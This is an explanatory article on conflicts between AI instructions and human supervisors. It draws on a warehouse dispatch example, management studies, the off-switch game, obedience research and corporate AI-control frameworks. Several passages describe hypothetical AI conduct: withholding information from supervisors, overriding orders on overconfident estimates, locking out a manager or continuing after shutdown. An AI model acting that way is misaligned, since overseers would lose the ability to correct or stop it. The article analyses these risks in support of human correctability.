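# When an AI's instructions conflict with those of human supervisors

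## How an AI's instruction comes to conflict with a supervisor's

AI systems now do some of the work managers used to do, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. They draw up shifts, assign tasks, score performance and propose whom to hire, and in a few shops an AI manages the staff outright. People mostly remain involved. *Algorithmic Management*, an article from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, cites a representative survey of Spain and Germany in which scheduling was the most common use, and scheduling tools tend to depend on what human managers enter. So a person who takes direction from an AI usually also has a human supervisor, someone with a recognised right to direct the work. Sometimes the AI's output conflicts with what the supervisor wants, and somebody has to decide which to follow.

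Suppose a warehouse worker's handheld scanner shows an order from the AI dispatch system to load lorry A first, but the shift manager says to load lorry B first. There is only one crew, both lorries have to leave that night, and the one that waits may miss its delivery slot. The instructions can conflict without anyone being careless, because the system may have the traffic reports while the manager has just spoken to an anxious customer.

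An instruction is an order that the organisation expects its recipient to follow, and the worker here has received two opposite ones. The conflict is different if the system shows its loading plan only to the manager, as a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. The manager then has to decide whether to back her own judgement against the machine's. If she rejects the recommendation (an override) and tells the crew to load B, the crew receives only one order. The conflict is different again if the manager directs the system. She may enter "B first" when the system's calculations favour A, and the system may flag a problem, ask for confirmation, or go ahead with A anyway. Here the AI is the subordinate, and its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do when its calculations conflict with its orders. These cases should be distinguished because advice for a manager weighing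 a forecast is of little use to a loader who has been given opposite orders.

Whether an AI's output is a recommendation or an instruction depends on how the organisation treats it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that proposes how to divide up work. In one arrangement, staff can question the proposal and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, the proposal becomes the default and employees must justify departing from it. The same program has far more influence over what people do under the second arrangement. Yasseri and colleagues therefore distinguish trust (whether people think the system is competent), reliance (whether they use its output) and authority (whether the organisation expects them to comply). A loader, for example, may rely on a dispatch system every night without trusting it.

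Interviews suggest that real workplaces contain both arrangements and a third. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) spent about an hour and a half with each of 16 American workers at their workplaces and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five were grouped under management: two crew members at chains, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. The AI assisted the doctors by flagging anomalies on scans or suggesting diagnoses. The doctors made the final decision, and disagreeing with the AI was part of their job.

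The banks' underwriting software was what Lee and colleagues call an arbiter. It approved or refused the loan, and the banker had to explain the outcome to the customer without knowing much about the reasons. Two branch managers described cases where medical costs or a natural disaster had led to a customer's bankruptcy, and they believed from experience that the system had missed something. They had few ways to register the exception or act on their disagreement.

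In the management group, the AI directed the work. One crew member described a person who came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. The recruiting director's software only made recommendations, but in practice these were close to instructions, because the team usually followed them and "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

Lee and colleagues call the resulting problem accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after the power to decide them has moved to the AI. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each arrangement is. The evidence on each role also came almost entirely from one kind of workplace, so the bankers' frustration might come as much from banking as from the AI's place in it. The researchers did not interview the executives who chose the systems.

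Lumen Learning's management course traces the principle of unity of command to a 1916 book by the French industrialist Henri Fayol. HRM Guide quotes the rule in translation: "For any action whatsoever, an employee should receive orders from one superior only." Fayol expected dual command to make subordinates hesitate and to set managers against each other. In the lorry example, loading B leaves an open task in the dispatch system, which may count against the worker's record, while loading A means openly disobeying the manager. Waiting for someone to resolve the conflict delays both lorries. Whichever lorry the worker loads, the crew learns that it can ignore one of its two sources of orders.

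The dictionary entry *Unity of command* records that many later theorists disagreed with Fayol, and many firms have people report to two managers at once. When two human managers disagree, they can work it out between themselves and give the worker one order. A dispatch system usually can't discuss a conflict with a supervisor, so the worker ends up deciding which instruction to follow.

### Who decides on paper and who decides in practice

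*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the warehouse, the shift manager has formal authority and the software has none, but that alone does not settle who has real authority.

In their model a superior and a subordinate look into several possible projects. The superior learns how the projects would turn out with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could land her with something much worse. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own checking, is

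EB + (1 − E)eαB

where B is what her favourite project would bring her, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The closer their aims, the higher α.

An example with invented numbers puts the dispatch system in the subordinate's place. The manager has time to investigate one loading decision in five (E = 0.2), the system finds a good plan nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and their aims mostly coincide (α = 0.9). She decides 20% of cases herself. In 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) she approves the system's plan on trust, and in the remaining 8% neither has found a good plan. Her expected gain is about 0.85B, against 0.2B if she ignored the system, so she has good reason to approve on trust. The AI therefore has real authority over nearly three quarters of the loading decisions, although she keeps all her formal authority.

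The same model implies that a superior will check a good AI less. The superior's gain from a little more checking is proportional to 1 − αe, which is 0.19 with the figures above but would be 0.55 for a system that finds a good plan only half the time. Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, who care about perks and promotion, but this part of their argument applies to any subordinate that knows more than its superior and has roughly the same aims.

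They also list conditions that push real authority downwards, including urgent decisions, several superiors at once, and overload. Overload is common. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the average American manager now oversees 12 people, and named AI as both a cause of the change and a justification for it. The model predicts rubber-stamping under this kind of load, though a head count doesn't measure how carefully managers check anything.

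Real authority can also come from controlling which options are shown. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, points out that whoever has this control can shape a decision without any right to approve it. If the dispatch screen shows the manager three loading plans out of dozens, most of the plans have been ruled out before she looks. On this account, her approval is meaningful only if she can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually refuse.

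An AI that disagrees with its supervisor might never say so. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ greatly from his superior's does better to withhold information, because a well-informed superior would overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI systems that act strategically, and suggests that what such a system has reason to share would depend on what it believes its supervisor knows. This is theory, not a finding about dispatch software, but it does mean that a capable AI's silence is weak evidence that it agrees.

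### Why the two disagree

The screen and the manager can give opposite orders for quite different reasons, and what would end the disagreement depends on the reason.

Often one side knows something the other does not. Miszczyński, Pieczka and Klimek (2026), in *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, interviewed 26 managers in Amazon's Polish warehouses, which often serve German customers. One recalled a summer when it rained in Germany for weeks, and everyone on site knew that orders would climb and that they should prepare overtime and call the agencies. The manager could not understand why headquarters, with all its customer data, had not made the connection. The remedy is to get the missing fact to whoever is deciding, and then see whether the two sides still disagree.

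That does not always happen. Another manager in the study put the error rate of the forecasts at 40 or 50%, and described a team that adjusted leave and overtime by hand without telling anyone higher up. The figure is one person's estimate, and Miszczyński and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through informal networks may have skewed their sample towards frustrated participants. Unreported adjustments keep the parcels moving, but they leave headquarters with no reason to fix the forecast.

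More information does not resolve a conflict when the goals differ. The dispatch system may minimise late deliveries across the region while the manager wants to keep one large customer, even if both have identical facts about both lorries. Someone with the authority to rank those goals has to do so. A manager in the Polish study complained that nobody had ranked the metrics, which contradicted one another but all had to show green. Lee and colleagues heard both sides of a similar conflict. A supply chain analyst said that people who ignore the system's output cause problems for everyone else, while a crew member wanted to know why the schedule always put the same colleague at the bar.

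Sometimes one side is wrong. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) drew on two years of research with workers at Amazon's fulfilment centres, including 16 interviews. Nearly all the workers said that the tracking system often misrecorded what they did. It logged one worker as being on a break for an hour when she had been working. It recorded another, who trained new staff, as idle because training involves hardly any scanning. Managers decided whether the record stood, and some workers thought that it helped to be on good terms with them. One worker also described managers hiding hours in the system to improve their own figures. Resolving such errors requires independent evidence, such as a check of what is in the loading bay, and over time a tally of which side turns out to be wrong, rather than a standing assumption that the machine, or the human, is at fault.

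An AI's instructions can also conflict with a supervisor's wishes because they are out of date. One worker in Cheon and Erickson's study explained that when the conveyor lines went down, the system kept counting misses against her as though the line were still running. An AI that disagrees with its supervisor may likewise be acting on conditions that have changed. For example, a manager might tell a dispatch system always to load shipment A first. If A's customer later cancels, the system may keep loading A first, following her order but acting against what she now wants. Fixing this doesn't require a more capable system. The order could have an expiry date, or the system could check with the person who gave it.

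A firm that confuses these causes will choose the wrong remedy. If it mistakes a difference of goals for an error, it will retrain a model that was working. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will hold a meeting about goals when it needs to fix an error. The worker on the dock usually can't tell which cause is responsible, because the worker sees only that the instruction on the screen differs from the manager's.

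People's habits also affect whether they follow a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's. Yasseri and colleagues note that either can lead to a bad decision. Sensible reliance means taking useful advice while remaining able to reject bad advice. If neither has looked at the lorries, a loader with automation bias loads A because the system recommends it, while a manager with algorithm aversion orders B for the same reason.

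There are three main views about what should happen instead. The first is that the human supervisor should always make the final decision, however good the AI's record. The second is that people should follow whichever of the two is more reliable on the question at hand, even if that is the AI. The third is that the organisation should settle in advance who decides which kind of question. For example, the dispatch system could decide the ordinary loading order, while the shift manager decides what to do in a customer's emergency.

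## The view that the human supervisor should have the last word

On this view the crew loads lorry B because the shift manager has ordered it, and the dispatch system's record makes no difference. Supporters want the person with the right to direct the work to be able to overrule the system at any point, and they want her decision to stand. They don't want a person to make every decision, and a dispatch system can still plan thousands of routes that nobody looks at.

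Part of the case is about accountability. If the manager makes a bad decision, the crew can complain about her, her employer can discipline her, and a court can ask her to explain herself. A dispatch system has no job or reputation to lose. Microsoft adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018, and in a later policy paper it called accountability "the bedrock for everything else". It reasoned that AI has to remain under human control because people must oversee the machines, and whoever designs and operates them must answer to everyone else. By contrast, the bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed had to explain loan refusals that they could do little to change. If the supervisor has the last word, the person who gets blamed for a decision also has the power to make it.

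But a person can answer for a decision she didn't make, as a restaurant owner answers for food the chef cooked. In the same way, a shift manager could answer for relying on the dispatch system, as long as she was free not to. So accountability is a good reason for her to have the power to overrule the system, apart from any legal duty of oversight, but it is not a reason for her to use that power on the lorries tonight.

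Supervisors also know things that are missing from the system's data. A shift manager, for example, may have spoken on the phone to an anxious customer who sounded ready to take their business elsewhere. Sometimes she can enter the missing fact and let the system recalculate, but the software may have no field for it, or the lorry may have to leave before she can. The system can't allow for a consideration that its designers left out, so it will tend to be overconfident in the cases where the manager knows better.

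But the system also has relevant information, such as the state of the traffic. If the manager always has the last word, her decision stands whether she is relying on the phone call or on a hunch. There is a fair amount of evidence on how often overrides improve decisions.

The argument from correction is stronger. People can correct a mistaken AI only if it accepts correction. Suppose the dispatch system's map wrongly shows a bridge as open. If the manager can override the system, a wrong override is likely to do no worse than delay some deliveries, and she can reverse it the next day. If the system can reject her override whenever it calculates that she is wrong, it will keep sending lorries to the closed bridge, because the calculation uses the same map. The argument holds even if the manager is wrong more often than the system, because people still need a way to fix the system's mistakes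 that doesn't depend on the system's own judgment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers for which the company assesses its most advanced models, and defines it as the point where a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down".

### Human control at Microsoft and OpenAI

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) summarises the code's one overriding objective as "humans must retain meaningful control over AI". Models must not try to evade human oversight. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that the code ranks human control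 above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the shift manager has barred the route through the city centre, and no other route gets the lorry there on time, a dispatch system built to this code would miss the delivery and tell her so.

Albergotti (2025) had already reported, in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that Microsoft would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* likewise favours systems that work within limits over highly autonomous ones. So far these are intentions, as the company is not yet training models on the code. It plans to publish a revised version around the end of 2026 and use that from 2027.

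Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, starts from the possibility that such training fails. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) proposes that companies treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's influence. He sets aside the problem of giving AI the right aims and focuses on containing it. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on what a model can see and do must sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them, and an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task".

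In the warehouse, the dispatch model would propose loading A first, but a separate and much simpler program would release the lorries. If the manager entered "B first", that program would hold A, whatever the model had calculated. Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave a record that people can read and the model cannot alter. A manager who checks the dispatch system's plan by reading the system's own summary has not really checked it. Nadella thinks adding a second AI to watch the first helps only so far, because a company can end up with one opaque model watching another.

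Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares giving the human supervisor the last word with how organisations already treat people. A brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because what someone can do is separate from what the organisation lets them do. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support the human supervisor in every case. Firms give more signing rights to analysts who prove reliable, so the comparison leaves open whether an AI's authority should grow with its record.

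OpenAI's position gives the AI more room to interpret instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec is now founded on faithfulness to human intent. Under it, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

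The word "ordinarily" matters. In the earlier case of the cancelled shipment, a system that followed the manager's intent would at least ask before continuing to load A. The drawback is that someone has to work out what she intended, and under OpenAI's approach the AI tries first.

These approaches differ when the manager enters "B first" and the system calculates that this is a mistake. A system trained on Microsoft's draft should load B, or report that it can't. Under Nadella's arrangement, the system's assessment of the order hardly matters, because something else enforces it. OpenAI's guidance seems to leave the most room for the system to ask whether she wants "B first", though she can still insist.

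None of the three settles which human has the last word. Nadella's authorised person is whoever the organisation authorises, and OpenAI's boundaries bind the manager as well as the model. If headquarters has set the dispatch system to prioritise punctuality across the region, a shift manager who overrides the system also overrides headquarters. The rule that "the human decides" then doesn't help the loader, because there are humans on both sides. The loader needs to know whether the shift manager's authority covers the loading order.

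### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley gave a mathematical version of the argument from correction. They asked when a machine would have its own reason to let a person switch it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" models an AI that is considering one action, whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The AI is trying to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U and has only probabilities for its possible values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the AI off.

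Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the AI considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on the human. If she knows U perfectly and chooses sensibly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, so its expected value to the AI is E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

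E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. An AI that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, because it can't learn anything new from the human's decision.

Suppose that the dispatch system is considering a change of route. It puts the probability that the change gains 10 at 0.6, and otherwise the change loses 10. The units could be hundreds of euros. Acting at once is worth

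0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

while waiting for a manager who always knows which case she is in is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The difference of 4 comes entirely from the bad route changes that she stops. A system whose only goal was to improve the company's results would let her keep her veto, even though it predicts that the change will improve those results on average.

The result assumes that the AI is pursuing the human's interests but is unsure what they are. A dispatch system with a fixed goal of its own, such as minimising late deliveries whatever the manager wants, would gain nothing from her veto and would meet that goal better if she couldn't use it.

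### Supervisors who make mistakes

No manager is perfectly informed. Suppose that she makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the route change is good or bad. She then allows a good change with probability 1 − e and lets a bad one through with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If the supervisor is wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1), waiting for her decision is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting without her. At e = 0.4, both are worth 2. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 1. The system therefore does better by deferring to her only when e is below 0.4.

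That threshold is the system's own error rate, since it expects the route change to be a mistake 40% of the time. This is no accident of the numbers. Let p be the probability that the AI's proposal is good, and let the gain and the loss both be S. Acting is worth pS − (1 − p)S, or (2p − 1)S. Waiting is worth p(1 − e)S − (1 − p)eS, which simplifies to (p − e)S. Waiting is better when

p − e > 2p − 1, that is, when e < 1 − p

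and 1 − p is how often the AI is wrong. (If p is below one half, the AI shouldn't act on its proposal anyway, and the choice is between waiting and stopping.) So with equal stakes and independent errors, the human should have the last word only if she makes fewer mistakes than the AI does. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants her to have it always. As AI systems improve, 1 − p shrinks, and a manager whose judgement was good enough last year may not be good enough now.

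It is generous to assume that the manager's errors are independent of the system's. If she looks at the same faulty traffic map as the system, she will tend to approve the bad changes that it proposes. In the extreme case she approves everything, and waiting for her is worth exactly 2, as if she weren't there. She may also approve bad changes because she is too busy to check them. The manager in the earlier example had time to investigate one decision in five. If she judges those perfectly and approves the rest unchecked, the average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, so most of the benefit of her veto is lost even though she can still use it on every decision.

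Unequal stakes can strengthen or weaken the case for waiting for the manager. Suppose that a bad route change loses 15 instead of 10, perhaps because it leaves a driver stranded overnight. Acting is now worth nothing on average, and waiting is worth 6 − 12e, which is positive as long as she is right more than half the time. The system should therefore wait even for a manager who errs 45% of the time, although she is less accurate than it is. Larger gains weaken the case for waiting. If a good change gains 30 and a bad one still loses 10, acting is worth 14 and waiting is worth 18 − 22e, so the system should ask her only if she is wrong less than about 18% of the time. The case for a human veto is therefore strongest where the AI's mistakes do much more harm than its missed opportunities. Waiting also takes time. If asking the manager does more harm than she would prevent, the system shouldn't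 ask, which is why nobody proposes that she approve every turn.

Those who favour the human have a strong reply to the argument, which the off-switch game seems to support on these figures, for following whoever is more accurate. They point out that the AI is using its own estimate of p. Suppose the AI is overconfident and puts the chance of a good change at 0.95 when it is still 0.6, and the manager is wrong one time in ten. By the AI's figures, acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it goes ahead without her. In fact acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. The AI has applied the rule correctly to a bad estimate, and so has ignored a manager who was much more accurate than it was. If an AI defers only when it calculates that deferring is worth more, an error in that calculation can remove the human check that would guard against it.

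### What obedience costs

Some of the same Berkeley researchers raised the main objection to unconditional obedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, opens with a self-driving car that should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

The off-switch game involves a single decision, whereas Milli and colleagues modeled a person who gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants, but she sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. One robot carries out every order. Another treats all her orders so far as evidence of her preferences and does what it infers she would most want. They proved that the second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, if it has the right model of her and reasons optimally. If the person never makes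 mistakes, the best robot simply obeys.

Over several months, the manager using the dispatch system has put refrigerated goods first on almost every warm night. One warm night she enters the wrong lorry number. A fully obedient system leaves the fish on the dock. A system that has learned from her earlier orders can tell that this one is probably a slip, because hundreds of her past decisions outweigh a single error. It doesn't need to know more about fish than she does. Full obedience does worse here because it ignores what her earlier orders show about her priorities.

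The result depends on the robot having the right model, and Milli and colleagues also examined what happens when it doesn't. The dangerous case is a model that leaves out something the person cares about, because a robot with such a model can do worse than one that just obeys. Suppose the dispatch system has variables for distance, temperature and delivery time but none for how close a customer is to leaving. When the manager puts an anxious customer first, the system can't represent her reason, so it treats the order as a slip, like the wrong lorry number. More orders of the same kind may not help, because none of the system's variables can explain them.

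Milli and colleagues suggested a way to catch some of these cases. A robot that has seen only a few orders has little basis for thinking it knows better. If its model implies that it should disobey even then, the model is probably wrong, and the robot should fall back on obedience. They concluded that a robot might sensibly decide when to follow orders, rather than always obeying, but should "err on the side of obedience". Their robot could only carry out an order or do something else, but the dispatch system can also ask "Did you mean lorry 14?", which catches the wrong lorry number with little effort and leaves the anxious customer's delivery alone.

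Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) applied the same worry to shutdown. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person wants while trying to provide it. Carey constructed cases where programmers' errors in the machine's model of human preferences could remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He concluded that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, for instance that one small component verified by people is correct, rather than the whole model.

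That is close to what Nadella recommends on practical grounds, and it is the most defensible form of the view. The system may reason about what the manager wants, question her orders and point out likely slips, but her ability to stop it shouldn't depend on what it concludes. She can still stop good route changes by mistake, and on the earlier figures the losses can be large. In return, the arrangement protects against an overconfident system, and this protection matters more when the system's confidence is harder to verify.

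### Orders an AI should refuse

Hardly anyone defends the version of this view on which the AI must do whatever the supervisor orders. Suppose the shift manager tells the dispatch system to schedule a driver for 16 hours without a break and record the shift as two shorter ones. A decent human dispatcher would refuse. The example isn't far-fetched, since one of the Amazon workers described managers who hid hours in the system to improve their figures. An AI that always obeyed would make this sort of thing easier, because the manager would no longer need a colleague willing to help.

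Even the companies that stress human control reject complete obedience. Woollacott reports that Microsoft's draft code forbids models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or to carry out offensive cyber operations, no matter which human asks. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version of the spec that was meant to cover every reason the company had for its models to refuse a request. The October 2026 revision puts more weight on judgement, on the ground that more capable models will meet situations that their instructions don't cover. A list of reasons is easier to check, but it is unlikely to include a case as specific as a 16-hour shift recorded as two.

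Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists then at Tufts University, worked out what reasonable refusal might involve in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015). Before accepting an order, their robot checks whether it knows how to carry it out, whether it is able to, and whether it can do so now. It then checks whether the person is entitled to give it that order and whether obeying would break a rule about what is permissible. In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot objected that this was unsafe, but walked after the person promised to catch it.

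When the robot refused, it told the person what it expected the order to lead to, which let the person supply the missing fact. Most refusals at work could go the same way. If the dispatch system objects that a driver is over the legal limit, the manager can reply that a second driver is joining at the depot, which resolves the objection. If she has no such answer, the system has good reason to keep refusing. The weakness of this exchange is that she could lie. The robot had no way to tell whether the person would really catch it.

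Human workplaces have long-standing norms about which orders a subordinate may refuse, but these may not carry over to machines. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what is proper in a relationship depends on each party's role. A boss may give an employee orders, for example, but not the other way round. They argue that features of AI such as immunity to fatigue and a probable lack of conscious experience affect how far such norms fit it. Some of a worker's usual grounds for refusing an order, such as exhaustion or danger to herself, would then hardly apply to a dispatch system. Harm to the driver could still be a ground for refusal, since it doesn't depend on what the subordinate is like.

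Earp and colleagues also note that an AI's provider shapes the relationship between a person and the AI. A human dispatcher's refusal to falsify a shift is the dispatcher's own decision, but when software refuses, the decision is partly the vendor's, and the manager may reasonably ask who gave the vendor a say in her warehouse. That question is easy enough to answer when the order is to falsify a record. It is harder if the product starts refusing lawful orders that its designers dislike, because a company outside the warehouse would then be overruling the person in charge of it.

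*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents with lower status in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, with one coordinating the others, so agents lower down might be less likely to refuse a harmful instruction. Simulated conversations between agents can't show how a dispatch system would respond to a human shift manager. But if the effect extends to human superiors, it is a problem for the view that humans should have the last word, because telling an AI that it is a subordinate, in order to keep it under control, might also make it more willing to falsify the driver's hours. Developers would need to test separately whether a model accepts correction and whether it refuses harmful orders, since a change that improves one could worsen the other.

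A supervisor can have the last word on whether an AI continues without having an unlimited right to make it do things, because refusing to act is different from resisting a stop order. If a dispatch system refuses to schedule a 16-hour shift because it believes the shift is illegal, the manager can still argue with it, schedule the driver by hand, or switch it off and use a spreadsheet. If the system is wrong about the law, she has lost a few minutes. But if it locks her out of the scheduling screen, or keeps running after she has switched it off, nobody can correct it if it is wrong. Under the argument from correction, an AI may therefore refuse an instruction but must not resist being stopped.

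Switching off a system that is steering a lorry at 80 kilometres an hour could kill someone, so "stop" has to mean bringing the lorry safely to a halt. The system also shouldn't obey a stop order from just anyone. Checking that the order comes from an authorised person isn't resistance, and neither is the self-driving car ignoring the child.

The hardest case is a stop order that is itself harmful. Suppose the manager can't get the system to falsify the driver's hours, so she orders it to stop recording them. If the system refuses, it is deciding for itself when people may switch it off, and an overconfident system would make the same decision for bad reasons. If it complies, the driver loses a protection. A system that accepts correction would stop recording, tell her that it objects, and note in a log she can't alter that she turned the recording off. That protects the driver only if somebody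 else at the company reads the log and has the authority to overrule her.

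## The view that the more reliable party should be followed, even when it is a machine

Supporters of this view would have the crew load lorry A, provided that the dispatch system has a better record on loading decisions than the shift manager. If her record were better, they would have the crew load B. Their argument goes like this:

1. What matters about the decision is the outcome, here how many deliveries arrive on time.
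2. On some tasks the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person does.
3. When the two disagree on such a task, people can't reliably tell whether this is one of the machine's mistakes.
4. So on those tasks people should follow the machine.

The conclusion applies only to tasks at which the machine is more reliable, so a system that plans loading well gets no authority over who deserves a promotion. It also lets people override obvious errors, such as a route over a bridge the driver can see is closed. Most of the argument depends on the claim that people can't pick out the machine's mistakes, which is also the easiest claim to doubt. If the manager could always spot those mistakes, she could follow the system the rest of the time and do better than either she or the system would alone.

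### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose that each night either A or B is the right lorry to load first. The AI picks the right one 90% of the time and the manager 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 nights, both are right on 72 (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2). They disagree on the other 26. The AI is right on 18 of those (0.9 × 0.2) and the manager on 8 (0.8 × 0.1).

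So the AI is right in only 69% of disagreements, although it is right 90% of the time overall. The manager's confidence in her choice should fall further, from 80% before she looks at the screen to about 31% (8 in 26) once she sees that the system disagrees. This is because the system agrees with her on most of the nights when she is right, not because her judgement has got worse.

The crew loads the right lorry on 80 nights if she overrides the system whenever they disagree, on 90 if she never does, and on 98 if she overrides it only on the 8 nights when she is right and it is wrong. Her overrides help if more than half of them are correct, but if she chose at random which disagreements to override, only 31% of her overrides would be correct.

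Shared errors, such as those from a faulty traffic map, don't change whether the AI or the manager is more likely to be right when they disagree. Nights when both are right count equally towards both records, so the AI alone is right on 10 more nights than the manager alone, which is the difference between their records. If the manager is also wrong every night the AI is wrong, they disagree on 10 nights and the AI is right on all of them. If they are never wrong on the same night, they disagree on 30 and the AI is right on 20. So the party that is right more often overall is also more likely to be right in a disagreement, as long as nobody knows anything more about the particular case.

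Sometimes the manager knows more than the system. Suppose that on one night in ten a customer calls to tell her something the system has no record of. On those nights she is right 90% of the time and the system 60%. On ordinary nights she is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, as before. Over 1,000 nights, always following the system gives 870 right answers (810 on ordinary nights and 60 on nights with a call). Following her on the 100 nights with a call and the system on the rest gives 900. On the nights with a call they disagree 42 times, and she is right in 36 of those.

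She may also think she has special knowledge when she only has a hunch. She loses 10 right answers for every 100 ordinary nights she wrongly treats as exceptions, so 300 such mistakes would cancel the benefit of the calls. If the system were right on 99% of ordinary nights, she would lose 19 right answers per 100 mistakes, and about 158 mistakes would cancel it. As the machine improves on ordinary cases, a manager has to be more selective about exceptions for her overrides to help. These figures are invented, and only field evidence on overrides can show how well real managers choose.

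### A large gap in medicine

The gap in accuracy can be much wider than ten points. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported results from a study of MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosis. Microsoft published the study in *Science* on 22 October. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

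In every 100 hard cases, those that only the AI got right must outnumber those that only a physician got right by 47. If their errors were independent, only the AI would be right in about 53 cases and only the physician in about 6. A physician who overruled the AI without any special reason would be more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

In an earlier version of this research, from June 2025, the system diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate of 19.9% (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). But The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the 21 physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They were also generalists facing cases that a hospital might well pass to a specialist. The October 2026 study partly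 meets both objections by allowing reference materials and adding ordinary emergencies, and the gap between the system and physicians, though smaller, is still very large.

A simulated case removes most of the private information that might justify an override. The AI and the physician can learn only what the case file contains, whereas a doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest. Evidence from real patients' records therefore helps. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a separate study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, that included real emergency cases. In one, an OpenAI model used the records to correctly identify a history of lupus as the likely explanation for the patient's condition. Across the experiments, the model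 matched and often outperformed doctors.

Testing the AI and the doctors separately doesn't show how often a doctor is right when she has read the AI's diagnosis and its reasons and still disagrees. She may just be stubborn, or she may be right more often than the separate scores imply, because some of the doctors who were merely mistaken will have changed their minds.

### How two aircraft avoid each other

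Aviation has had to settle what people should do when a machine and a human give opposite orders. Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, explains that the system's computer sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to track each one's distance, direction and altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time until each nearby aircraft will be closest to the airliner.

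At cruising height, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend, follows with about 35 seconds left. The pilots carry it out by hand, and the calculations assume they start within five seconds.

The two aircraft's computers coordinate their advisories, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The computers choose directions that keep the flight paths from crossing, so the lower aircraft, even if only slightly lower, will normally get the order to descend. This coordination doesn't involve equipment on the ground, and in 2002 air traffic controllers learned of an advisory only when a pilot reported it by radio.

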